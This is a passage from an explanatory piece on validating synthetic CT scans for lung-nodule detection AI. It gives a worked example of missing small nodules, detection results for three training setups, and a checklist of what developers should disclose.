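The small synthetic nodules might be present but look unusual, so two radiologists check 100 of the listed small-nodule positions in each set, without knowing which scans are real. They agree that there is a nodule at 94 of the real positions and 9 of the synthetic ones, so most of the small synthetic nodules are missing. If the evaluator had asked only whether the scans looked real, the radiologists would probably not have noticed the missing nodules, because lungs without small nodules look normal.

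Compression is a plausible cause. If the voxels are 0.7 mm wide and the generator works on scans compressed eightfold in each direction, each compressed cell is 5.6 mm wide, which is wider than a 5 mm nodule. The developer can test this by compressing and expanding real scans without generating anything. If the small nodules disappear, training the generator further will not be enough to restore them.

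Finally, the evaluator trains the company's program in three ways and tests each version on scans from other hospitals, with 1,000 real nodules in each size group. The table shows the share of nodules found at a rate of one false alarm per scan:

| Training data | Below 6 mm | 6 mm or more |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans only | 74% | 90% |
| Real and synthetic scans, original labels | 66% | 92% |
| Real and synthetic scans, labels below 6 mm removed | 74% | 94% |

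With the original labels, the program is trained on empty patches of lung marked as nodules. For the last version, the company removes those labels and sets the training software to ignore the listed positions, because about one in ten of them does contain a small nodule.

The evaluator rejects the scans as test data. A program that finds 78% of small nodules in real patients would seem to find only 11% here, because most of the small nodules listed in the labels do not appear in the images. The scans are also unsuitable for training a program to find small nodules or for estimating how common such nodules are. The company can defend using them as extra training data for finding nodules of 6 mm or more, provided it corrects the labels, keeps the real scans in the training set and tests the program on real patients.

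### What to disclose

If the company in this example reported only its histograms and Fréchet distance, a buyer would have no reason to suspect a problem. In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) warn that the rapid adoption of synthetic data in medical AI is creating unwarranted confidence.

Zamzmi and colleagues provide a template that covers most of what a user needs. It has entries for the intended use, the generation method, the results for all seven criteria, task and reader tests, known biases and failures, and instructions for use. It also has a detailed section on the reference set, including its size, patients, scanners and preprocessing.

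The template has no separate entries for several things that can change how a reader interprets the results. A report should also include:

- the margins, and whether the evaluator set them before seeing the results
- the real-to-real baseline for each score, with the number of patients and images on each side
- the feature settings, software versions and encoder
- any score that the developer used to train or select the generator
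- how many versions the developer tested, and how many images someone removed before the evaluation
- how often segmentation failed in real and synthetic images
- which planted faults each score detected, and at what strength
- results for each subgroup and lesion size, including groups too small for a firm conclusion
- the uses that the evaluator rejected, and why
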